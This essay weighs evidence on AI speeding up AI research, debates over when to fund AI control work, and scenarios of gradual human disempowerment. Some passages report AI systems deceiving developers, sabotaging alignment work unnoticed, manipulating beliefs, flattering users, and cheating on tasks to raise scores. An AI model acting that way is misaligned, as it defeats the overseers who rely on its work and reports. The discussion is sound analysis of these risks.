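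Winning at 64 per cent of these moments doesn't make Mythos Preview the better researcher, because the test used only moments at which the researcher is known to have gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how often each kind of moment comes up in ordinary work, so a combined score, which would be roughly 42 per cent, isn't a fair estimate of overall judgement either. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since the newer model faced the same moments as the older one.

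Anthropic also cites an outside measure from METR, which estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. This length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. Anthropic's own examples fit the claim of acceleration less well. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the result depends heavily on which models a writer picks.

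### What happened when METR ran trials

A company's output per engineer doesn't show what its engineers would have done without AI, but a randomised trial can. In its first such trial, using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20 per cent longer to finish their tasks. The developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

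That result is now old, and it is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. The developers were using tools from early 2025, before models could do hours of work on their own, and many were working on large projects they already knew very well. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is harder to dismiss, because every survey of uplift depends on people being able to judge their own uplift.

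METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these are the developers who gain most from AI, the trial leaves them out and underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on any one task.

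Becker and colleagues therefore consider the new data unreliable evidence of how AI tools now affect productivity. Some developers turned down paid work to keep using AI, which is weak evidence that the tools had improved, since people don't usually do that for a tool that slows them down. But the developers in the first trial also liked their tools, and they were wrong about how the tools affected their productivity.

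Surveys inside AI companies have the same problem and some others. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of staff who used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

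Studies that struggle to find people willing to work without AI can instead give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

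The pilot is a fairer test than a survey, and the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 is large. That gain can't be compared directly with Cotra's tenfold uplift, because the pilot has no group working without AI. If Fable 5 did make people ten times as productive on this task, Opus 4.6 would already have made them about five and a half times as productive. The task also has a clear goal and a number to improve, like the tasks AI does best. The two models could differ less at deciding which experiments are worth running.

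### Another explanation for the faster benchmarks

Progress on benchmarks can speed up without AI helping with research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with the acceleration.

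*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, includes a comment on METR's report that breaks Epoch's scores down by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no acceleration at that time, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, to four times its original pace.

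On this reading, Anthropic's scores began rising faster because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, a year later than OpenAI did, and feedback played no part. Both companies' scores seem to rise in a roughly straight line before the change and in a steeper straight line after it, which fits this explanation. An accelerating feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

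This is a good reason not to treat the index as proof that AI caused the acceleration, but it does less damage to METR's overall conclusion. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it mainly claims that AI kept progress fast a year later. The evidence for that claim is largely redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it rules out the simpler explanation. The scores are also sparse and noisy, and a line that is slowly getting steeper can look straight for a year.

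Before METR's assessment, people who had studied the question disagreed about what to expect. In a small forecasting pilot in 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) gave different odds of a sharp acceleration. Participants in a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published its findings in 2026, were also divided, partly because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

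If METR is right, that forecast was much too low. But new measurements may not settle the older disagreement, because someone who thinks experiments are the real constraint can accept that progress has doubled and still expect it to level off when chips run short.

### Feedback without a breakaway

Feedback has the most evidence of the properties that make up foom. Anthropic's researchers use Claude to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some of their findings go into the next Claude. People are still part of this loop. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

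It is harder to say whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger, because labour seems to have grown far more than he would have expected from two years' worth of progress on the index.

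He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. A doubling can't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

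Davidson also answers people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If the same amount of research effort now produces faster progress, then the third stage, from effort to better models, must be stronger than people thought, which would also make an intelligence explosion more likely. The only other explanation is that another input, such as staff or experiment compute, grew faster. This is a real possibility, since Tadepalli says it about experiment compute and one of the researchers METR interviewed said it about hiring. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

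A doubled pace is also much slower than foom. If it lasted, a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take six months. An explosion would need the pace to keep rising. Cotra thinks it might, and by a naive extrapolation superintelligence would then arrive within a year. That is much faster than most forecasters expected, and close to the upper end of what people mean by foom. That timeline depends entirely on the acceleration compounding, and so far the public data show only one change of pace at Anthropic.

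That change came gradually. Code output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. By March 2026 its staff were reporting large gains, and the change of pace is visible in the ordinary index for released models. Anyone following the subject closely had months to notice, though they could not have known how strong the internal models were. A steady rise in the past does not rule out a jump later. But in the one laboratory that outsiders have examined closely, AI began to speed up research while people were still doing much of it, which is how Christiano expected it to start.

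There is less evidence on locality, because METR examined only one company. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can say whether their research has sped up more or less than Anthropic's. If nostalgebraist is right about the benchmarks, OpenAI sped up first and led for a while before Anthropic overtook it. This is only a weak precedent for a race in which AI does the research, because on this account OpenAI's lead came from a new training method rather than from feedback. Anthropic's redactions are consistent with either side of the argument. The company believes it knows things that would speed up its rivals, as a project about to pull away would, but it also believes those rivals could use them as soon as they read them.

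## Whether to work now or wait

Nobody can infer the probability of foom from METR's figures, so people have to decide how urgent control work is without knowing it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would at some point deserve a fair amount of effort. But he doubted that people should make that effort long before they knew what the systems would look like.

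### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expects people to know much more later. In 2019 nobody knew what structure advanced AI would have, how businesses would use it or on what terms they would buy it. Resources can also grow while people wait, so there will be more to spend once the problem is visible. He thinks these reasons are enough to justify waiting in most areas of life, and that anyone who wants to start early has to show why AI is an exception.

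Foom would be an exception to the case for waiting. Nobody could predict when it would happen, so the work would have to start now, an argument Hanson called "perfectly plausible" for someone who accepts the scenario. Suppose the average wait for AI is two centuries. If AI comes as one big lump, it has a 1 in 200 chance of coming in any given year, and even that may justify preparing for it to come next year. If it comes through many small steps, the wait might be 10 per cent longer or shorter than two centuries, so it would not come next year.

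The interviewers asked about field-building, which means recruiting and training researchers so that a research community is ready when it's needed. Hanson asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said it would be crazy to build a field that far ahead, because doing so is useful only shortly before the field's work is needed. But he accepted that the answer changes if the work will be needed in about the time it takes to build the field. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on how far away advanced AI is.

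In 2019 he thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several. Earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations, and he saw no sign that the latest one was different. AI researchers usually gave estimates of 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted them because the answers depended on the question. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the estimates were about twice as long as when it asked when computers would be able to do almost everything. That is a good reason to distrust the surveys, but it doesn't show that the longer estimates are right.

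Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) also argues that detailed knowledge of how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. Where a failure could hurt bystanders, as with cars and aeroplanes, liability insurance could cover the losses. Hanson argues that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will buy far more analysis once such detailed knowledge is available.

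He didn't object to groups with small budgets exploring scenarios with correspondingly small chances. But he was puzzled that so many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios and still thought the work was terribly important right now. He also worried in 2019 that years of early public alarm would teach people to dismiss the subject as fear-mongering just before it became serious. That is a reason to be careful with public warnings, but it hardly applies to technical research that the public never hears about.

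### Whether more people can make up for lost time

Hanson defended the same position in 2019 in the comments on Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. The post lists dangers that don't depend on foom, and much of the discussion was about whether work on them could wait. Hanson wrote that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". If he is right, ten thousand researchers could do in one year what a hundred would do in a century.

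Several commenters doubted this. One pointed out that putting a thousand times the resources into a scientific field hasn't made it advance a thousand times as fast. The easy discoveries may have run out, or progress may depend on a few exceptional people who would have done the work anyway. Researchers in a very large field also have a harder time finding and building on one another's best work. Another commenter added that as a field becomes more specialised, newcomers need more years of training before they can start on its open problems.

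A third compared control research to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have been fifty times as fast. Someone else guessed from experience with software that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a project that takes ten people ten years would take a thousand people about three years and four months and use 33 times as much labour, so a hundredfold increase in staff would make up for less than seven lost years.

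The rule is a guess, and the commenter who proposed it also gave an exception. Some problems, such as public-key encryption, need a single breakthrough that a small team can make. Many teams can work on such a problem independently, and the chance of success rises with the number of teams. Nobody has shown which kind of problem AI control is. It probably includes both kinds, so it makes sense to start early on the parts that can't be hurried.

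Dai thought the safest approaches depend on hard philosophical problems that might take a century to solve, so waiting for a clear ten-year warning before starting would be "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin when people could study variations on real systems. Dai asked why they couldn't do both.

Dai also pointed out that keeping a researcher off control work this year doesn't create an extra researcher ten years from now. Funders can save money, but their savings would add little, because once the warning signs are clear there will be plenty of other money, and qualified people will be as hard to find as they are now. Hanson replied that there is nothing to discuss unless somebody can move something from one use to another. Dai answered that people and money could go to a different good cause today, which is a real alternative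 but not the same as saving them for AI.

Hanson thought a few people should work on any problem that everyone will eventually face, so they can warn the rest when they see it coming. He distrusted calls for more than that, because researchers in most fields want more money for their own field. That distrust is sensible for a funder, but it doesn't fit everyone he was answering. Dai said he took no salary for his work on the subject, and that Christiano was paying for other people's research with his own money.

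A disagreement about dates underlay these arguments. Christiano had given a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty; neither period is over yet. Hanson called the estimates "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them.

### Why a small chance of foom might be enough

Another commenter in the same discussion accepted that work on gradual takeoff could wait but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that if foom and gradual takeoff are equally likely, and a gradual takeoff would provide enough evidence to attract ten times as much funding, then people who are already convinced should spend their money on the foom case, because more reluctant donors will fund work on gradual takeoff.

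Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had set out this argument more fully for the Global Priorities Project. In a slow takeoff, they expected the public to take AI at least as seriously as climate change, which might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also understand much better what they were dealing with. An extra piece of work today would therefore make little difference in a slow takeoff and much more in a fast one.

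They limited this advice to technical research. Anyone choosing a broader strategy also has to consider how the choice affects the chance of a fast takeoff. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain. It would be hard to understand, which makes it a bad design to have during a fast takeoff. But the same difficulty might make it bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. People who planned only for foom would overlook that advantage.

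How likely foom has to be depends on how much people gain by waiting. A simple model makes this clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the authors above uses it. Let p be the probability of foom. A unit of work done now is worth f if foom comes and g if takeoff is gradual. If people hold the unit back until they know more, it is worth R times g in a gradual takeoff and nothing in a foom, because it comes too late. The expected values are:

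work now = p × f + (1−p) × g

wait = (1−p) × R × g

Working now is better when

p/(1−p) > (R−1) × g/f

The left side is the odds of foom. On the right, R−1 is what people gain by waiting if takeoff is gradual, and g/f is the ratio of the value of today's work in the two cases. The table gives the probability of foom above which working now is better than waiting.

| Value of waiting (R) | Today's work equally useful in both cases (g = f) | Today's work ten times as useful in a foom (g = f/10) |
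|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | 80% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Hanson's conclusion is correct in the upper part of the left-hand column. If waiting makes work five times as valuable and today's work is equally useful with or without foom, working now makes sense only if foom is at least 80 per cent likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument supports using the right-hand column, where 29 per cent is enough. Someone who gives foom a probability of 1 per cent would still wait in every row except the last, where R is 1. There, waiting brings no gain, so the case for starting now doesn't depend on foom.

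The probability in the model is the chance that foom comes before people would otherwise have started work, which may be much lower than the chance that it ever comes. If the chance of foom is 1 in 200 each year, as in Hanson's case, and saved resources grow by 5 per cent a year, then saving them for one more year risks 0.5 per cent of their expected value for a gain of 5 per cent. By this arithmetic, saving is better even for someone who is certain that AI will eventually arrive in a foom.

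But the arithmetic treats every unit of work as equally valuable. The first few researchers on a problem usually each achieve more than the thousandth, so some of the work should start at once even if most of the money should be saved for later. This supports Hanson's idea of a few people keeping watch. It also means deciding how much work to do each year instead of choosing between now and later.

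### Ord's and Cook's answers

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered work against all threats of human extinction or permanent ruin. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that another danger, or another part of this one, mattered more. They might also find that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later (an R above 10).

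Ord nevertheless advised doing a lot of work early. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later, and it helps to find out early if a movement is heading in the wrong direction. Training also does more good for people who have longer to use it. He therefore recommended field-building and strategy for the next decade and more specific research in the decades after that. His last reason for starting early was that some research has many stages that must be done in order. He was least sure of this reason because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

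Ord and Hanson largely agree about specific research but disagree about field-building, mostly because they expect human-level AI at different times. Ord relied on a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, while the most prominent researchers gave 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, which is within one researcher's career. If it takes a century or more, as Hanson expects, the people who joined the field in 2014 will have retired or died before anyone needs them.

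Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question into a calculation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money that donors have set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

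yearly change in money = interest − spending

yearly change in research = spending^η

If η (eta) is less than 1, returns diminish. At 0.5, for example, spending four times as much in a year buys only twice as much research, so it is better to spread the money over several years. The chance of success rises with the amount of research along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. A computer program then looks for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the years in which AGI might arrive.

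The full version adds spending on influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it. It also discounts later success by 2 per cent a year, mainly because some other disaster might come first. The table shows roughly how much of the capital the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If it is moderately hard | If it is hard |
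|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3 per cent a year, so donors were spending too slowly in every case. The right-hand column has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, early spending falls on the flat part of the curve, so it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but there is no time to do this if AGI is close.

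This result does not depend on foom. The funder hurries because AGI might come before the money has done any good, and because money buys less when it is spent all at once. Hanson's warning signs appear in the model as a "fire alarm" that goes off when AGI is close. He argued that warning makes waiting more attractive, but in Cook and Corlouer's calculations a fire alarm raises the best rate of spending beforehand. That result is unreliable because the equations allow η to differ before and after the alarm. This means comparing two different powers of a sum of money, and the answer depends on whether the sum is measured in dollars or millions of dollars.

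The model's roughly forty inputs deserve similar caution, since Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each estimate, "sometimes no more". His estimate of the available money started from about $32 billion of wealth among donors, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Less than three weeks after publication, FTX went bankrupt and that money was gone, so R turned out to be zero for that part of the capital. Hanson's argument about saving leaves out this risk.

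Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If outsiders do most of the research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. Even within the model, the best schedule usually beats spending only the interest by just 5 to 15 per cent.

A mistake about dates does more harm. A follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compares funders who expect AGI soon with funders who expect it later. In its model, a funder who is nearly certain of the later date gains 40 per cent on the measure of success by learning that the earlier date is right and changing plans. The opposite correction gains 20 per cent, so overestimating the remaining time does about twice as much harm in this model as underestimating it.

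### How much waiting gains in late 2026

R combines several factors that have changed since Hanson and Ord wrote. It rises with how much people learn while they wait and with the growth of whatever they save. It falls if others will be doing much more of the same work later, or if the work has stages that nobody can speed up.

People already have much of the knowledge that Hanson wanted to wait for. He asked for detail about how AI does concrete tasks, and researchers can now study systems that write most of the code at Anthropic. Two of Ord's four reasons why early research might be wasted have become much weaker. AI is less likely to be the wrong risk to worry about, and researchers no longer have to guess what kind of system to study. His other two reasons, that AI companies may do the work anyway and that future tools may make it easier, are as strong as ever.

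Some of the benefit of waiting therefore remains. The systems that could escape control would be more capable than today's, and if Yudkowsky is right that about half the problems appear only after an AI learns to deceive its developers, researchers may not have seen those problems yet. The technology might also change. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2035, possibly after current methods have reached their limits and other companies have overtaken today's leaders. Much of the research on today's models might then be out of date.

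Hanson's dates look much worse than his reasoning. Forethought's longest scenario has fully automated AI research by 2045, more than seventy years before the earliest date that Hanson, in 2019, thought probable. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but under them the field may need to be ready in one, nine or nineteen years, and all three timelines are well within the range where even Hanson thought field-building could make sense.

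Forethought's answer depends on what a person has to offer. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who want to reduce the risk of an AI takeover should probably concentrate on the next few years, when there will be too few of them. Donors may achieve more if AI takes longer, because organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums. Donors might eventually also be able to hire any number of AIs as researchers, without having to train them. Dai similarly argues that money can wait but people can't. Forethought describes its note as rough, and adds that postponing even work meant for later dates sometimes has drawbacks.

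Dai's prediction that later funding would be plentiful also looks right. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety among other causes. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits a further 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, but the fund's purposes are much wider than safety. The main example Anthropic gives is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

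*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of these future donations, estimates that donors will want to give about $6.8 billion to AI safety in 2028, but that the field will be able to use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. By 2032, about $20 billion would have built up unspent. From 2033 the field could use all the money offered, and by 2035 more than twice as much. Nobody can forecast donations this precisely, but if the general pattern is right, a donor who saves money until 2028 will be adding it to a large sum that the field can't yet use.

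*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* shows what this means for a small donor. Suppose other people will give a cause $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor already splits their own giving evenly between the two years, an extra $100,000 would raise this year's total by 9 per cent or next year's by 1 per cent. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, a dollar next year is worth about a ninth of a dollar now. Even Ord's tenfold gain from better knowledge would then give an R of only about 1.1. The post also warns that the expected money may come late or go to other causes.

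Two other posts reach the same practical conclusion. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* recommends donating before the best opportunities are fully funded, although its author once suggested saving money to donate later. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that new researchers need time to become useful and that organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust. Giving too early would therefore do little harm compared with giving too late. Both posts come from people who want more spending on AI safety, so Hanson's warning about such appeals applies to them, but the point about training and trust doesn't depend on who makes it.

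There is still a respectable argument, made in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. Bostrom (2026) models when to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people who are alive now and will otherwise die. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause is worthwhile only if safety work makes unusually good progress once the finished system is available. It also requires someone to be able to stop at that point, which nobody could do in a foom.

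For a researcher who could start today, R is probably close to 1. Waiting would bring some better tools and more relevant systems to study, but the researcher would lose years of experience and enter a more crowded field. R is less clear for money. It could be below 1 for the next few years, but well above 1 if AI researchers become available for hire. At an R of 1.2, starting now is justified if the probability of foom is at least 17 per cent, or 2 per cent if today's work is ten times as useful in a foom. In 2014, with Ord's R of 10, these thresholds were 90 and 47 per cent.

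A low R means that people gain little by waiting, but the work may still not be worth doing. If Hanson is right that the usual checks would cope with a gradual takeoff, g is close to zero, and a low R alone is no reason to do the work.

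## Reasons for urgency when takeoff is gradual

Hanson thinks early work on AI control has little value in a gradual takeoff, because law, competition and politics would restrain AIs much as they restrain companies. Other writers, some of whom also doubt foom, expect those checks to fail however fast or slow takeoff is. Much of their argument is about alignment, or giving an AI aims that match what people want. Wei Dai drafted a short list of their reasons in August 2017 and posted it in 2019 after reading Hanson's article on lumpy AI services.

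### Property, cost, time and persuasion

In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Dai first considers whether people in a gradual takeoff might live comfortably on what they own while AIs do the work, as pensioners live on their savings. He doubts that property rights would hold between parties with very different abilities. If he is right, it makes little difference whether one AI surpasses humanity or millions do so together.

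One reply is that AIs would need property law to trade with each other, and that any AI that robbed humans would alarm the weaker AIs. This protects people only if the AIs keep treating them as members of the same system. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who honestly plead for them. But humans make all the important decisions, and some care only about their own growth and security, so the monkeys keep the forest only as long as the humans let them.

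Dai's next reason is that giving an AI aligned aims, and safeguards that stop those aims drifting, makes it cost more to design and run. If the first human-level AIs on the market lack these features, aligned competitors may never catch up. A commenter replied that any usable design includes controllability, since a completely uncontrollable AI is useless. The commenter called this the easy control problem and thought full value alignment was a different and probably much harder problem.

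That distinction fits Hanson's view that owners look after their own controls, but it answers only part of Dai's point. Customers will pay for an AI that does what they ask now. They have much less reason to pay for good behaviour in the distant situation Dai worries about, where AIs run most of the economy.

He also argues that a handover could be slow for AIs and quick for people, even if property rights hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people control 99 per cent of all wealth and AIs control 1 per cent, and that people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and AIs' by 30 per cent. AIs would have more than half of all wealth after about 22 years and 90 per cent after about 32. By then people would be nearly five times as rich as at the start, and nobody would have stolen anything from them. To an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, those 32 years would be like 3,200.

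Hanson answers that every generation loses control of the world to the next. He would accept much of what Dai wants to prevent, so here they disagree more about values than about forecasts. Most people accept being replaced by their children partly because their children share much of what they care about. Whether AIs would share enough of it depends on how people build them, which is a large part of what control research is about. Another commenter cited an Isaac Asimov story in which machines guide humanity. Dai took this as a suggestion that AIs might be more moral than people by default, which he found somewhat plausible but did not expect.

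Dai's last reason for urgency is AI persuasion. By the time alignment is obviously difficult to everybody, superintelligent AIs may not be far off, and they could probably manipulate people's beliefs with propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai wrote that he wouldn't know how to secure his own mind without an equally capable, aligned AI. In his 2024 debate, Hanson relied on competition between many AIs to prevent such manipulation. Competition helps if some of the AIs try to inform people accurately, but if they are all trying to sell something, it makes them more persuasive.

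### Losing influence without a takeover

Another commenter asked Hanson what would happen if AI took years to push humans aside, but the economic incentives were too strong for anyone to stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this possibility in detail, in a scenario with no sudden jump in ability and no AIs plotting together.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human work and cooperation. As AI replaces human work, the paper argues, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate choices also lose force.

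In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. People can buy things mainly because somebody pays for their work. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave even autocrats a reason to build schools. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Ideologies have also depended on human followers, and one that ruined its followers tended to disappear. Such an ideology might last much longer if AIs could keep spreading it.

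Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example of culture that spreads through machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable personality called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data, and models from other companies now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human oversight makes decisions more slowly than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Workers stop training for jobs that AI might take, which makes employers readier to use AI. Companies that profit from the change can spend money on shifting laws and public opinion in its favour. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little control over what happens, as in the invented example above. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer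 afford necessities.

The drift could begin while people still have their jobs. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, human workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If such teams win business while producing work that departs from what people value, having a human on the team doesn't protect people from the drift.

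Tom Davidson makes the best objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If human labour is worth nothing and AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may keep their wages very low, and governments can tax what they earn. Davidson therefore expects wealth to concentrate in a few human hands, which he considers a serious danger, but he doesn't expect all humans to lose control. A few dozen people run the most important governments and AI companies. If alignment works, their AI advisers will tell them where they are heading, and he sees no reason for them to keep competing until they lose everything. He guesses that universal disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

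This is a strong reply to the claim that everybody loses, though it won't reassure people who own little. It also assumes that ownership guarantees control. But British ministers, judges and tax collectors all act in the King's name, and he doesn't give them orders. British monarchs did notice that they were losing power, though, and fought to keep it, and one of them was beheaded. If that is the right precedent, everyone will notice the transition.

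Davidson then tried to make the scenario as convincing as he could. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so the companies gradually stop selling AIs that give unwelcome warnings, and people adopt beliefs that justify whatever keeps them competitive. To keep up, they use AIs that are slightly misaligned and return less and less of what they produce. He found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought such a large cultural change unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and in this future older generations may not die.

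Davidson agrees with Hanson on timing. People will understand a gradual problem much better once it has started and can use powerful AI against it, which "suggests punting work on this". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues, however, that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Military commanders, for example, could keep the right to overrule an AI long after they can no longer judge its advice. This is a good reason to start measuring human influence now, because later measurements will need a baseline, but a weaker reason to start on remedies.

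Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would slide towards disaster without resisting. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar account by Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. Just as the belief that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, the belief that AI is about to take over could provoke resistance long before any AI was able to do so. However, Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI may itself cause a social upheaval, which could be more disruptive than the technology.

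He is right that a slide without opposition is hard to believe. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. The result probably depends on how much bargaining power people have when they start to resist. Strikes work while employers need workers, and tax revolts work while governments need taxpayers. So if the scenario is realistic, it is a stronger reason for early political action than for early technical research.

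### Flaws that compound

Anthropic describes a danger that comes from AI research itself. In one of the three futures that Favaro and Clark consider, AIs design their own successors, and the misalignment that is rare in today's models becomes more frequent and less understood from one model to the next, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell whether this is happening.

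AI control can be urgent even without foom. Anthropic expects that even if AI advances rapidly, most people would feel change at the pace of its bottlenecks, since elections would still happen on schedule and a drug's long-term effects would still take decades to observe. The urgency depends on how many flaws each generation of models passes on compared with how many it inherited. Suppose a flaw affects 0.1 per cent of a model's decisions and becomes 1.5 times as common in each generation. After ten generations, it affects nearly 6 per cent. If it instead becomes 0.9 times as common in each generation, the share falls to about 0.035 per cent.

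Ten generations of models might take five years or ten weeks. A slower pace gives people more time to inspect each model, but it reduces the flaws only if people find and correct them.

Anthropic also describes a hopeful alternative, in which AIs are aligned enough and good enough at research to find solutions that people have missed. Davidson gives a reason to expect one extreme or the other. He expects companies to set millions of AIs to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If those AIs are reasonably well aligned, they will make some progress, and the next generation will be better at it. If they are badly aligned, they may sabotage the work or simply not try very hard. He thinks people would probably notice the lack of effort but might not notice the sabotage.

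Some early experimental evidence favours the hopeful version. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) describes a test by the company Weco AI in which an unsupervised AI agent rewrote another agent, whose job was AI research, through seven versions in eight days. The rate at which the rewritten agent cheated, by raising its score without doing the task properly, fell from 63 to 34 per cent, or by roughly a tenth with each version.

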